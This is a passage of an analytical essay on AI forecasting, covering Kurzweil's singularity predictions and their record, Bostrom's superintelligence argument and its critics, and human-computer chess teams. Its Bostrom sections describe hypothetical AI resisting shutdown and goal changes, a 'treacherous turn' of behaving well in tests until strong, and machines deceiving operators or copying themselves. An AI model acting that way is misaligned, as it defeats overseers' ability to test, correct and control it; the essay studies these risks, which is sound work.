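
### A singularity of enhanced people

Searle contrasted Kurzweil with writers who want people to work with machines, but the merger Kurzweil predicts is itself a form of augmentation. Kurzweil expects billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, to communicate with neurons and extend human thinking. This would put the computer inside the person's head, unlike in Engelbart's example of an architect who uses a separate computer to draw and calculate.

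The machine part would soon do nearly all the thinking. Kurzweil treats the capacity of the biological brain as fixed and expects the machine part to at least double every year. An implant that started with 1 per cent of the brain's capacity and doubled every year would have 1.28 times the brain's capacity after seven years and more than 10,000 times after twenty. Kurzweil accepts this and counts the result as human because it grew out of human civilisation, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". Someone who identifies the person with the biological brain would call the same outcome a very gradual replacement.

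In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Eden (2016) finds that careful accounts of the singularity all combine acceleration, a sharp break in history and superintelligence. They disagree about who becomes superintelligent. In one scenario, artificial minds do, and they may threaten human existence. In the other, people do, merging with their technology and overcoming disease, ageing and hunger. Eden places Kurzweil in the second and attributes much of the confusion in the debate to the use of "singularity" for both.

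On this reading, Kurzweil and the supporters of augmentation disagree about how soon and how far people will merge with machines as much as about whether they will. Licklider, Engelbart and Kurzweil all wanted machines to help people think better. Licklider left open how long the partnership would last, while Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge within decades. Cowen's freestyle player corrects a chess program now and then, whereas a person with Kurzweil's implant would do one part in 10,000 of the thinking. Cowen also doubts that people and machines will physically merge at all.

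Eden's classification leaves out a step. Kurzweil expects a separate machine to reach human level by 2029, well before the merger is complete, so his forecast includes the scenario of artificial minds before that of enhanced people. He expects the machines to serve anyone who prefers to stay unenhanced, using only a trivial part of their power. In one of his book's imaginary dialogues, Molly, a woman from 2004, asks George, a machine from 2048, what happens if she wants to stay as she is. George promises to be devoted to her either way. Bostrom worries that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a machine would keep such a promise.

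In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, set out the company's goal of "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people but helps each user pursue their own aims, partly through devices such as smart glasses. He contrasted this with directing superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. His goal combines a capability close to what Kurzweil forecasts with an arrangement close to Engelbart's. It also suits Meta's business, since the company sells smart glasses and makes its money from individual users. The system is supposed to serve the user's goals, but a user who supplies only the goals is no longer much of a partner in the work.

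### Can the growth continue?

Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, defines the singularity more narrowly than Kurzweil does, as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He does not discuss a merger, but his arguments still apply to Kurzweil, who also expects machines to improve their own designs in ever faster cycles.

One of them concerns diminishing returns. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and its first redesign adds 50. If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total rises from 150 to 175, then to 187.5, and never passes 200. If every redesign instead adds 50 per cent, the total passes 5,700 after ten rounds. A system can therefore keep improving itself for ever without its intelligence growing explosively. In Bostrom's growth equation, the rate of improvement likewise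 depends on effort relative to difficulty.

Kurzweil can reply that his theory predicts diminishing returns within a single paradigm, and that a new paradigm restarts the growth. By 2001 this had happened four times in computing. That is a small number of cases from which to infer a law, and a new way of building circuits is different from a new way of making a system more intelligent. On the other hand, Walsh doesn't show that the gains shrink by half, or by any particular amount. His example proves only that self-improvement need not run away.

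Walsh argues that being good at a task differs from being able to improve at learning tasks, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but researchers had made the improvements to deep learning itself, with difficulty. That was a fair description in 2016. Developers have since begun to use AI systems to write code and run experiments for later systems, which has narrowed the gap. Kurzweil's forecast requires the gap to close, but it remains open while people still choose what to research.

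Walsh also points to the limits of computation. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work. A planner who can just manage 50 deliveries by checking every combination could manage only 70 with a million times the computing power, an increase that would take twenty years if power doubled every year. Kurzweil can answer that people face the same limits and get by with good approximations, so a machine can far outperform us without solving such problems exactly. Walsh grants that much of AI works this way, but adds that for some problems even the approximations have limits.

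Kurzweil accepts that computing has physical limits but places them far beyond the human brain. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach these limits in the 21st century. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he calculated that it would reach them late in the century. This is a large change in nine years, but it does not affect his forecast for 2045.

Walsh's mathematical quibbles also weaken Kurzweil's case somewhat. Exponential growth never becomes infinite, as Kurzweil acknowledges, and it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil nonetheless wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because it rises by the same proportion every year, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes.

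Still, Walsh expected machines with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, or roughly between 2046 and 2056. He thought people might have to painstakingly program much of that intelligence themselves, which might make its effects on society less dramatic. He also urged governments to start planning for AI's effects on work and for the effects of even quite limited AI on war. He disagrees with Kurzweil mainly about how quickly change will come, and his view of what to do now is close to Searle's.

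### How his predictions have fared

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel he published in June 2024, Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Many people found the 2029 date eccentric in 2005, but it now falls within the range forecasters debate.

Kurzweil's older predictions are easier to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the late 1990s, lists many for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 he counted for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale. A separate group of volunteers made its own assessment. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a later, similar exercise in which volunteers rated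 105 statements about 2019.

| Judge | Year predicted | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in the later exercise | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The judges called the remaining predictions in each row partly correct or could not decide on them. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found only 7 per cent accurate.

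Much of the gap comes from how people read the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009. He counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. When a technology seemed only a few years away, he called the prediction essentially correct because he had been forecasting decades rather than single years.

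The score also depends on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the statement about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. That is a score of 50 per cent if the statements are counted separately, but zero if the sentence is treated as a single prediction. Several predictions may also depend on one trend, so a single correct guess about computer prices can be counted many times. A percentage is a poor measure of skill unless it allows for difficulty, since anyone can score well by predicting the obvious. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for predictions this specific, but he had no good way to calculate the score expected by chance.

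Kurzweil's own score is too generous to measure his reliability, and the pattern of his errors is more informative than any of the totals. A commenter on Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps had arrived, though late, while carbon nanotube chips showed no sign of arriving. Many of the worst failures for 2019 involved virtual reality, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Luu reports that Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected to reach that point in 2029, so his predicted date had slipped by 18 years in the 15 years since his first forecast.

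This matters for the dates Kurzweil gives for human-level AI and the merger. His prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is mainly about software, which he has been better at predicting. The merger requires nanobots that work safely inside living brains, which combines new hardware with biology. Judging by his record, human-level AI is more likely than the nanobots to arrive on time. People would then share the world with separate artificial minds at least as capable as their own for longer than he expected, and their safety during that period would depend on whether anyone could control those minds.

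## Bostrom's argument about superintelligence and its control

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that if machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them, much as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. We do get to build the machines, but he thinks we would probably have only one chance to make them safe, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop us from replacing it or changing its preferences.

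Bostrom opens the book with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl that could help them build nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls before bringing one home. An elder answers that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and most of the flock flies off to look for one. The few who stay behind soon find it hard to work out how to tame owls without one to practise on, and Bostrom leaves the ending open.

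### From several paths to one dominant system

Bostrom considers five paths to superintelligence. Engineers could build it as software, or scan a human brain in fine detail and run a copy on a computer. Biologists could raise human intelligence, for instance by selecting embryos. People could connect their brains to computers, as Kurzweil hopes, or become more intelligent collectively through better networks and organisations. Hon's amplified teams are a small-scale example of this last path.

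Bostrom doubts that any route relying on people would reach superintelligence first. Organisations run by people work at human speed, so even a radical improvement in their networks could bring only a slow rise in intelligence. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, lists the advantages of software that Bostrom considers enormous: people can edit it, expand its memory and processing power and, as Kurzweil also stressed, copy it.

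Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence the takeoff. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a summary of his chapter on the subject, lists three possible speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a slow takeoff, governments could pass laws, see how they worked and amend them, whereas in a fast one people would have to rely on preparations they had already made. Bostrom takes the faster takeoffs very seriously, though he does not rule out a slow one.

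The speed of the takeoff also affects how many superintelligent systems there would be. Suppose one project is a month ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects go through it almost together. If it lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence about three weeks before the rival's takeoff begins. Bostrom thinks such a lead might give the first system a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological superiority to dominate the world. He also devotes a chapter to the case in which several powerful systems coexist, where he discusses wages and unemployment under the heading "Of horses and men".

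### Why intelligence would not make a machine safe

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. Brundage gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. We would find this very odd in a person, but it involves no contradiction.

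Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an AI whose goal is to count blades of grass can't finish if somebody switches it off, and with more computers it could check its count more often. So it would have a reason to resist its owners even if it bore them no ill will.

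Giving a superintelligence a harmless-sounding goal may not make it safe. The AI developer Ben Goertzel quotes several of Bostrom's examples in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book. For example, a machine with the goal of making us smile might paralyse our faces into constant grins. If its makers forbade it to interfere directly with our facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

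Bostrom worries that tests that would normally expose such a flaw could miss it because of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goals once it is strong enough to prevail. Its good behaviour in the laboratory would then be very weak evidence of what those goals are.

Bostrom divides the possible remedies into limits on what the machine can do and ways of shaping its goals. Its makers could confine it, restrict its resources or set tripwires that reveal dangerous behaviour. They could also give it explicit rules or have it learn human values. Another method he lists, "augmentation", is to start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines would be one form of augmentation, but it would help only if enhanced people arrived before separate superintelligent machines.

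### A case that does not depend on a date

Unlike Kurzweil's forecast, Bostrom's argument does not depend on dates. In his preface, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence seemed somewhat likely to arrive this century, but that he was not claiming a breakthrough was near or that anyone could predict its date precisely. He also gave little weight to extrapolations from past economic growth, and thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously. He mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy's doubling time fell from 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers to 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another change on that scale would bring it down to about two weeks.

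Bostrom cited a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). His argument depends less on that date than on the chance that superintelligence arrives before anyone can control it.

For example, suppose that learning to control superintelligence takes thirty years of research, and that superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within 25 years and an even chance of arriving within 50. Someone who looks only at the 50-year figure might wait twenty years to start. The research would then finish in year 50, with an even chance of being too late. If it started today, it would finish in year 30, and the chance of being too late would be only a little over one in ten. Brundage complained that many newspaper critics missed this. They pointed to the limits of AI in 2015, which showed at most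 that superintelligence was not close.

Bostrom also thinks researchers may get little warning, because the search for AI could seem to be getting nowhere until an unexpected breakthrough shows that the goal is very close.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers, as Searle did, that the first stage deserves the most attention. But it assumes that people can do useful research early, which the sparrows in Bostrom's fable found hard. If methods that work on weak systems fail on strong ones, thirty years of early research might achieve less than five years just before the takeoff.

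Early research could be useful sooner if weaker systems need some of the same safeguards. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, argues that the danger depends more on a machine's goals than on its intelligence. He imagines a narrow AI that maximises investment returns regardless of the consequences and triggers a war to profit from it. If he is right, even someone who cares only about intermediate-level AI has reason to support research on giving machines suitable goals.

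### What the speed of takeoff depends on

Bostrom analyses the speed of takeoff with a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a project doubles its effort but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, intelligence rises no faster than before.

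At first, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom calls the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it the crossover. After that, the system's optimization power might be proportional to its own intelligence, I. The result then depends on how recalcitrance changes as I grows:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = aI, and intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance is proportional to I, the two effects cancel. Then dI/dt = a, and intelligence grows along a straight line.
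- If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, every gain makes the next one easier. Then dI/dt = aI², and starting from I = 1 the solution is I = 1/(1 − at), which becomes infinite at time 1/a.

The table starts each case at I = 1 with growth of 10 per cent a year (a = 0.1).

| Years after crossover | Recalcitrance proportional to I | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance proportional to 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
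| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | Infinite at year 10 |

No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so in the last case some physical limit would have to take effect before year 10. The dispute over an intelligence explosion is largely about which column is closest to the truth. Early observations would hardly settle it, because the three columns differ by only about 1 per cent after a year.

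The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who anticipated much of Bostrom's book, described the explosive case in a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes. In that scenario, AI systems double their own speed through their work two years after reaching human level. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky's calculation gave a date of 2021, and Goertzel notes that Yudkowsky has since repudiated parts of the essay.

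A takeoff's speed also depends on the constant a. Linear growth would be extremely fast if a machine's intelligence increased by its original amount every day, and exponential growth would be slow if its intelligence doubled once a century. Bostrom doesn't estimate a, though he thinks the doubling time could be as short as a few seconds in some scenarios.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at machine speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks. If it ran on a personal computer, its owners could give it thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that these gains could be made only once, and that people had probably made them already.

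The objection has held up well about reading, because developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the start, so the models won't have a large body of unread text left to learn from when they reach human level. It has held up less well about computing power. Large models already need expensive hardware, but training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it can then run many copies.

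### Could a machine keep improving itself?

Benthall (2015) used Bostrom's relation in *Don't Fear the Reaper* to argue against an intelligence explosion. He thought recalcitrance might well rise with intelligence, because a system would find the easy improvements first. As an example, he examined prediction, which almost any plan requires, in a machine that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new data.

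Such a machine can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its prior beliefs without data, because they are by definition the beliefs it had before seeing any. It can collect better data, but the speed of collection depends on the outside world. Benthall concluded that a machine could not keep improving its predictions merely by rewriting its own code, and that policy should concentrate on data access and storage.

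Benthall is wrong to claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom writes that recalcitrance may rise once the easy gains are gone, and that a fast takeoff could still happen if the rise is moderate and optimization power grows quickly enough. Benthall also doesn't show how far human-level systems are from the limits he describes. A machine could become far better than people at prediction and still fall well short of perfection. Bostrom also never assumed that a machine would improve only by rewriting its code, since his scenarios include buying computers and absorbing new information.

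Benthall says his argument is not decisive, but he shows that a growing system would depend on outside chips and data, which gives people some opportunity to monitor it or slow it down.

Brundage reports other doubts. Hanson argues that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks through many separate mental modules. He sees no single way to improve them all, so he doubts that one project could outpace the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it improve faster, which weakens the case that more effort brings faster progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines may hit a wall of complexity that brains also face, which could explain why whales are not superintelligent despite their larger brains.

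These are all reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, but none gives a value for recalcitrance. Researchers can now start to measure the feedback, because AI systems do part of AI research.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

Bostrom's relation treats intelligence as a quantity, but Benthall points out that Bostrom gives no unit for it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, calls Bostrom's neglect of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument. The technology writer Kelly (2017) goes further in *The AI Cargo Cult* and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could, yet nobody ranks squirrels above people. Kelly sees intelligence as many different abilities and objects to a graph in Bostrom's book that puts a mouse, a chimp, a village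 idiot and Einstein on one line.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, though. A decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete, even if distances and times can't be added together. Likewise, a machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would be superintelligent however many kinds of intelligence there are. Goertzel cites a similar reply from Chalmers, that intelligence can be a grab-bag of capabilities as long as technology can keep improving some of the key ones.

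Kelly can answer that engineering involves trade-offs, so no single machine will outdo us at everything. But he expects people to combine different kinds of artificial thinking into complex systems that exceed us in many ways. Specialised programs working together could be hard to control even if none of them was good at everything.

Kelly's objection is stronger against claims of exponential growth. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential increase in computation and complexity. So the same progress can look exponential on a chart of computing power and linear on a chart of levels. It makes no sense to ask which column of the table is right until someone chooses a measure. In 2017, Kelly had found no evidence that AI's performance was improving exponentially by any measure, though later data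 could overturn this claim.

Kelly also criticises what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Cowen makes a similar point about clinical trials. This is good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure every disease within months. The argument is less reassuring about control, since a machine might need few slow experiments to deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers.

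### How likely is the disaster?

Goertzel agrees with much of Bostrom's book. He expects human-level AI sooner than most of the experts Bostrom cites, and thinks far greater intelligence would follow in much less than the sixteen years Kurzweil allows. He mainly objects that Bostrom proves disaster is possible but writes as though it were likely. He says nobody worries that their head will reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that admires Chairman Mao, even though the laws of thermodynamics allow it.

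A mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be indifferent to people, but Goertzel points out that AI systems won't be picked at random, because people will build, teach and use them. He also questions how widely machines would share the intermediate goals, which Bostrom predicts for a "broad spectrum" of agents without giving a percentage. Goertzel suggests that in a contest between machines, a system that insisted on preserving itself and its goals might lose to one free to create very different successors.

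Bostrom's case for research doesn't require disaster to be likely. As Goertzel acknowledges, even a 1 per cent chance of human-level AI arriving soon would deserve attention if its arrival were very likely to end in extinction. But a reader choosing between this research and other good uses of money needs to know whether the chance of disaster is 50 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and the two theses can't supply that number.

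Goertzel's optimism depends on how well people teach the machines. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he criticised leading firms for mostly adding ethical adjustments to their models after the public noticed problems. He found this "not especially inspiring" as a guide to how the firms would behave with human-level AI.

### Drexler's alternative: many services

Drexler (2019), working at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, also challenged the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He agrees that AI could speed up AI research until it needs very little human work, but sees no reason for a single self-improving agent to do this research. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research. Developers might use one tool to search for better network designs, another to run tests and another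 to monitor finished products. The technology as a whole would improve ever faster, but no single tool would have to redesign itself or pursue anything beyond its current task.

Drexler expects this process to produce a growing range of bounded services, including services that develop new ones. His favourite example is a superintelligent translation service, which might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but would only turn one text into another. Drexler argues that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build and would offer customers little that such services could not. He also thinks people could supervise the applications they release without slowing down basic research.

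Drexler warned that focusing only on full automation would distract people from how partial automation of research already speeds up further automation. If Drexler is right, intermediate-level AI is central to Bostrom's problem, and people who share Bostrom's fears should watch today's research tools closely.

Drexler doesn't claim services would be safe. They could empower bad actors, make products more addictive, or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also says researchers need to study how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

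His claim that general agents offer no compelling value looks weaker now that AI companies sell agents that carry out long and varied tasks. Many customers evidently would rather delegate a whole project than order each service separately. His model allows for agents with bounded tasks, and developers still train new models separately from the products they sell. But a task's bounds become harder to identify as the task gets longer and vaguer.

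### When to build it: Bostrom's later work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumed that the transition to superintelligence had gone well and asked what would give human life meaning once machines could do everything better. People might also lose the practical reasons for many activities outside paid work, such as shopping or teaching their own children. The book is about life after the transition, so it has little bearing on how much attention intermediate-level AI deserves.

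In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if their risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97 per cent.

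The figure of 97 per cent depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a maximum of 33 per cent. Kelly's criticism of thinkism is also relevant, because people who die while the new treatments are in trials would gain nothing from them. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and if safety research lowers the risk, a delay can be better than either. In Bostrom's models the best delay is often no more than a few years, though it can be much longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly.

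Bostrom's advice for many cases is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly to the point where they could deploy AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest during this pause, because researchers will have the real system to study. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the message as a case for going ahead and leaving any pause until the very end.

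Bostrom's treatment of safety tests is in tension with his earlier warning about a treacherous turn. In one of his models, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance of failing each test, so testing usually exposes the most dangerous systems. But a system that behaved well only until its release would pass. If such systems are a real possibility, the tests are less useful than the model implies, and a short pause may not be enough.

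In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does favour speed under a wide range of assumptions, but Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. A section of his 2014 book had already argued that this perspective favours speed, though the book's main concern was the long-term future of humanity. In a 2003 paper, he had shown that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they made extinction less likely.

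In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set this wider analysis aside for future work that "might never get done". A reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently by Bostrom, says he would not endorse the narrower perspective all things considered. So the paper is not evidence that he now wants to rush.

Bostrom still doesn't share Searle's priorities, although he now gives intermediate-level AI a larger part in his argument. He warns that systems just short of AGI could help people make new bioweapons, fly swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics or start a major war. Like Cowen, he expects clinical trials to delay any medical benefits. He sees both points as reasons to keep the period of intermediate-level AI short. But he sees some value in living with weaker systems for a while, since one of his worries about a pause is that the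 world would lose the chance to learn from them and adapt.

In a footnote, Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through a continuous process of advances and deployments rather than a single launch. He thinks his conclusions should still apply. But his advice to pause just before deployment would be much harder to follow, because developers would already have deployed most of the system and nobody could say when the pause should begin.

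## What chess teams of humans and computers showed

Computers overtook people at chess through years of small improvements, much like the gradual process Bostrom now allows for. Players recorded their games throughout, so chess is useful for studying how much a person adds to a machine at each stage. Cowen relied on chess more than on any other evidence.

### Two amateurs with three computers

In May and June 2005, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored a freestyle tournament on an internet chess server, with a first prize of $10,000. Contestants could consult programs, books and other people. PAL entered two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware that it was developing. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor version playing without human involvement scored 3.5 points out of 8 in the main event. A 32-processor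 version with human help scored 4. Its developers had installed it only two days before the tournament and had not fully tested it. Neither version reached the quarter-finals. An unknown entrant called ZackS led the field with 6.5.

Cowen's model of the human-AI team was based on ZackS, two amateurs from New Hampshire: Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator. Cowen gives their ratings as 1,685 and 1,395, though ChessBase printed two slightly different figures for Stephen. In a passage quoted by New Savanna, Cowen says such ratings would not make them formidable even at a local club. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his partner, who was rated above 2,600. Their opponents also used computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that many people suspected Garry Kasparov of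 secretly helping them. Kasparov denied it and added that it would not have mattered, because "only the moves they played count".

The two men described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and relied mainly on the programs Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they usually picked no more than three candidates, using their own experience or the programs' agreement. Each man then analysed different lines. When one of them found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the programs' assessments. They knew how each program tended to play, since Stephen had played more than 10,000 games with chess programs on the server. They thought they could see what the programs missed because of the "horizon effect", in which a program searches a fixed number of moves ahead and misses what comes just after.

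They won the final by 2.5 to 1.5, with one win and three draws. In the game they won, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of engine games, and on the 16th move they played a pawn advance he had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. On the 23rd move, almost every engine preferred a different pawn move. They considered that move for some time but moved their queen instead, because they expected this to force Dobrov to put his own queen on a bad square.

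Cowen thought ZackS were the best at combining the advice of different computers. That fits ZackS's own account, but most of the other leading entrants would not reveal their methods, so nobody can be sure that the grandmasters did this less well. The other three semi-finalists were all grandmasters, so strong chess evidently helped too. ZackS probably didn't win by luck, since they finished a full point ahead in both the qualifier and the main event. Their win shows that knowing the programs well could make up for a very large gap in chess skill, at least in 2005.

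### Regan's comparison of teams and programs

Cowen looked beyond a single tournament by using rankings compiled by Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess. Regan first compared freestyle teams with computers in 2010, using the program Rybka 3 to evaluate their play. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) repeated the comparison with the newly released Stockfish 4 at about the time Cowen's book came out.

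Regan took all eight tournaments in the PAL series, which ran from 2005 to 2008. They gave him 850 performances of at least 100 moves each. He compared these with 849 performances by computers playing alone in the same years, about half from international computer competitions and half from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between programs. He used three measures of quality:

- **Move matching** is the percentage of moves that were the same as Stockfish's first choice.
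- **Raw error** is how much worse the moves were than Stockfish's choice, on average, by Stockfish's own evaluation.
- **Scaled error** is the same average, but a mistake counts for less when one side is already ahead. Regan added it because people make noticeably larger raw errors in uneven positions.

Both error measures leave out positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.

Freestyle teams supplied half the performances, so they would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places if they had played as well as the computers. They took 85 on move matching, but slightly less than half on both error measures. Regan attributed the error results to the CEGT programs, which made much smaller errors than the programs at the other computer events.

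A team can match Stockfish's moves more often than a program does and still have a larger average error. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 30. Its average error is 0.03 pawns per move. A program that matches on 60 moves and loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the other 40 has an average error of 0.02. Average error is closer to what decides games. Matching partly measures how much a player resembles Stockfish, and a team that plays whatever several programs agree on will probably often agree with one more program. But the CEGT matches that Regan highlighted allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had 60 or 90 minutes for the game plus a few seconds per move. The extra time may explain some of the programs' advantage.

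Regan acknowledged that Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players could. He thought it could still detect differences in quality, just as a net that lets most particles through can still be used to compare how many are in two bodies of water. He had changed the judging engine because many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which might have biased his first study in their favour. He also ran a comparison that included computer events from the five years after the last PAL tournament. He considered it biased against the teams because they had used older programs, but they kept their lead on move matching.

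Cowen suggested that no program would recognise the teams' best play, because it was too deep for a machine alone to evaluate. If so, Stockfish would have counted some of the best human contributions as errors. But nobody could then have told those moves apart from real errors, so this possibility isn't evidence in the teams' favour.

A more serious problem is that Regan did not compare each team with its own programs running on the same computers without the people. The teams also differed from the computer entrants in hardware, software and preparation. His figures show that freestyle teams played extremely well by the standards of 2008, but they are weaker evidence that the people were the reason.

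### As the engines improved

Two months after his book came out, Cowen considered whether the partnership was ending in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *What are humans still good for?* (2013). He listed four ways a person could still help an engine: steering its search away from unpromising moves, noticing where several programs disagreed and making them look deeper, managing the clock, and preparing an opening trap for a particular opponent. He expected all of these except the use of disagreements to get harder as programs improved. Even with disagreements, people would often have to search deeper to find a serious one, and would find it harder to know which program to trust.

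Whether people still added anything also depended on how much time the players had. Cowen cited a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts, some of whom thought that people no longer helped in a ninety-minute game but still did at one day per move. Around 2008, the best teams had been stronger than programs alone at ninety minutes. He said that all of this needed systematic testing. He also imagined somebody who trains to help a program read medical scans and corrects its mistakes for thirteen years. Each year this person takes longer to find an improvement, until they have nothing left to add.

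If slow games were the last place where people could help, correspondence chess should show it. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines and gives them plenty of time. ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final* lists a limit of 50 days for every ten moves. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has published the results of the first 32 world championship finals. The ICCF's own figures for the two most recent finals come from two reports by Tani (2025, 2026), both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

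| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
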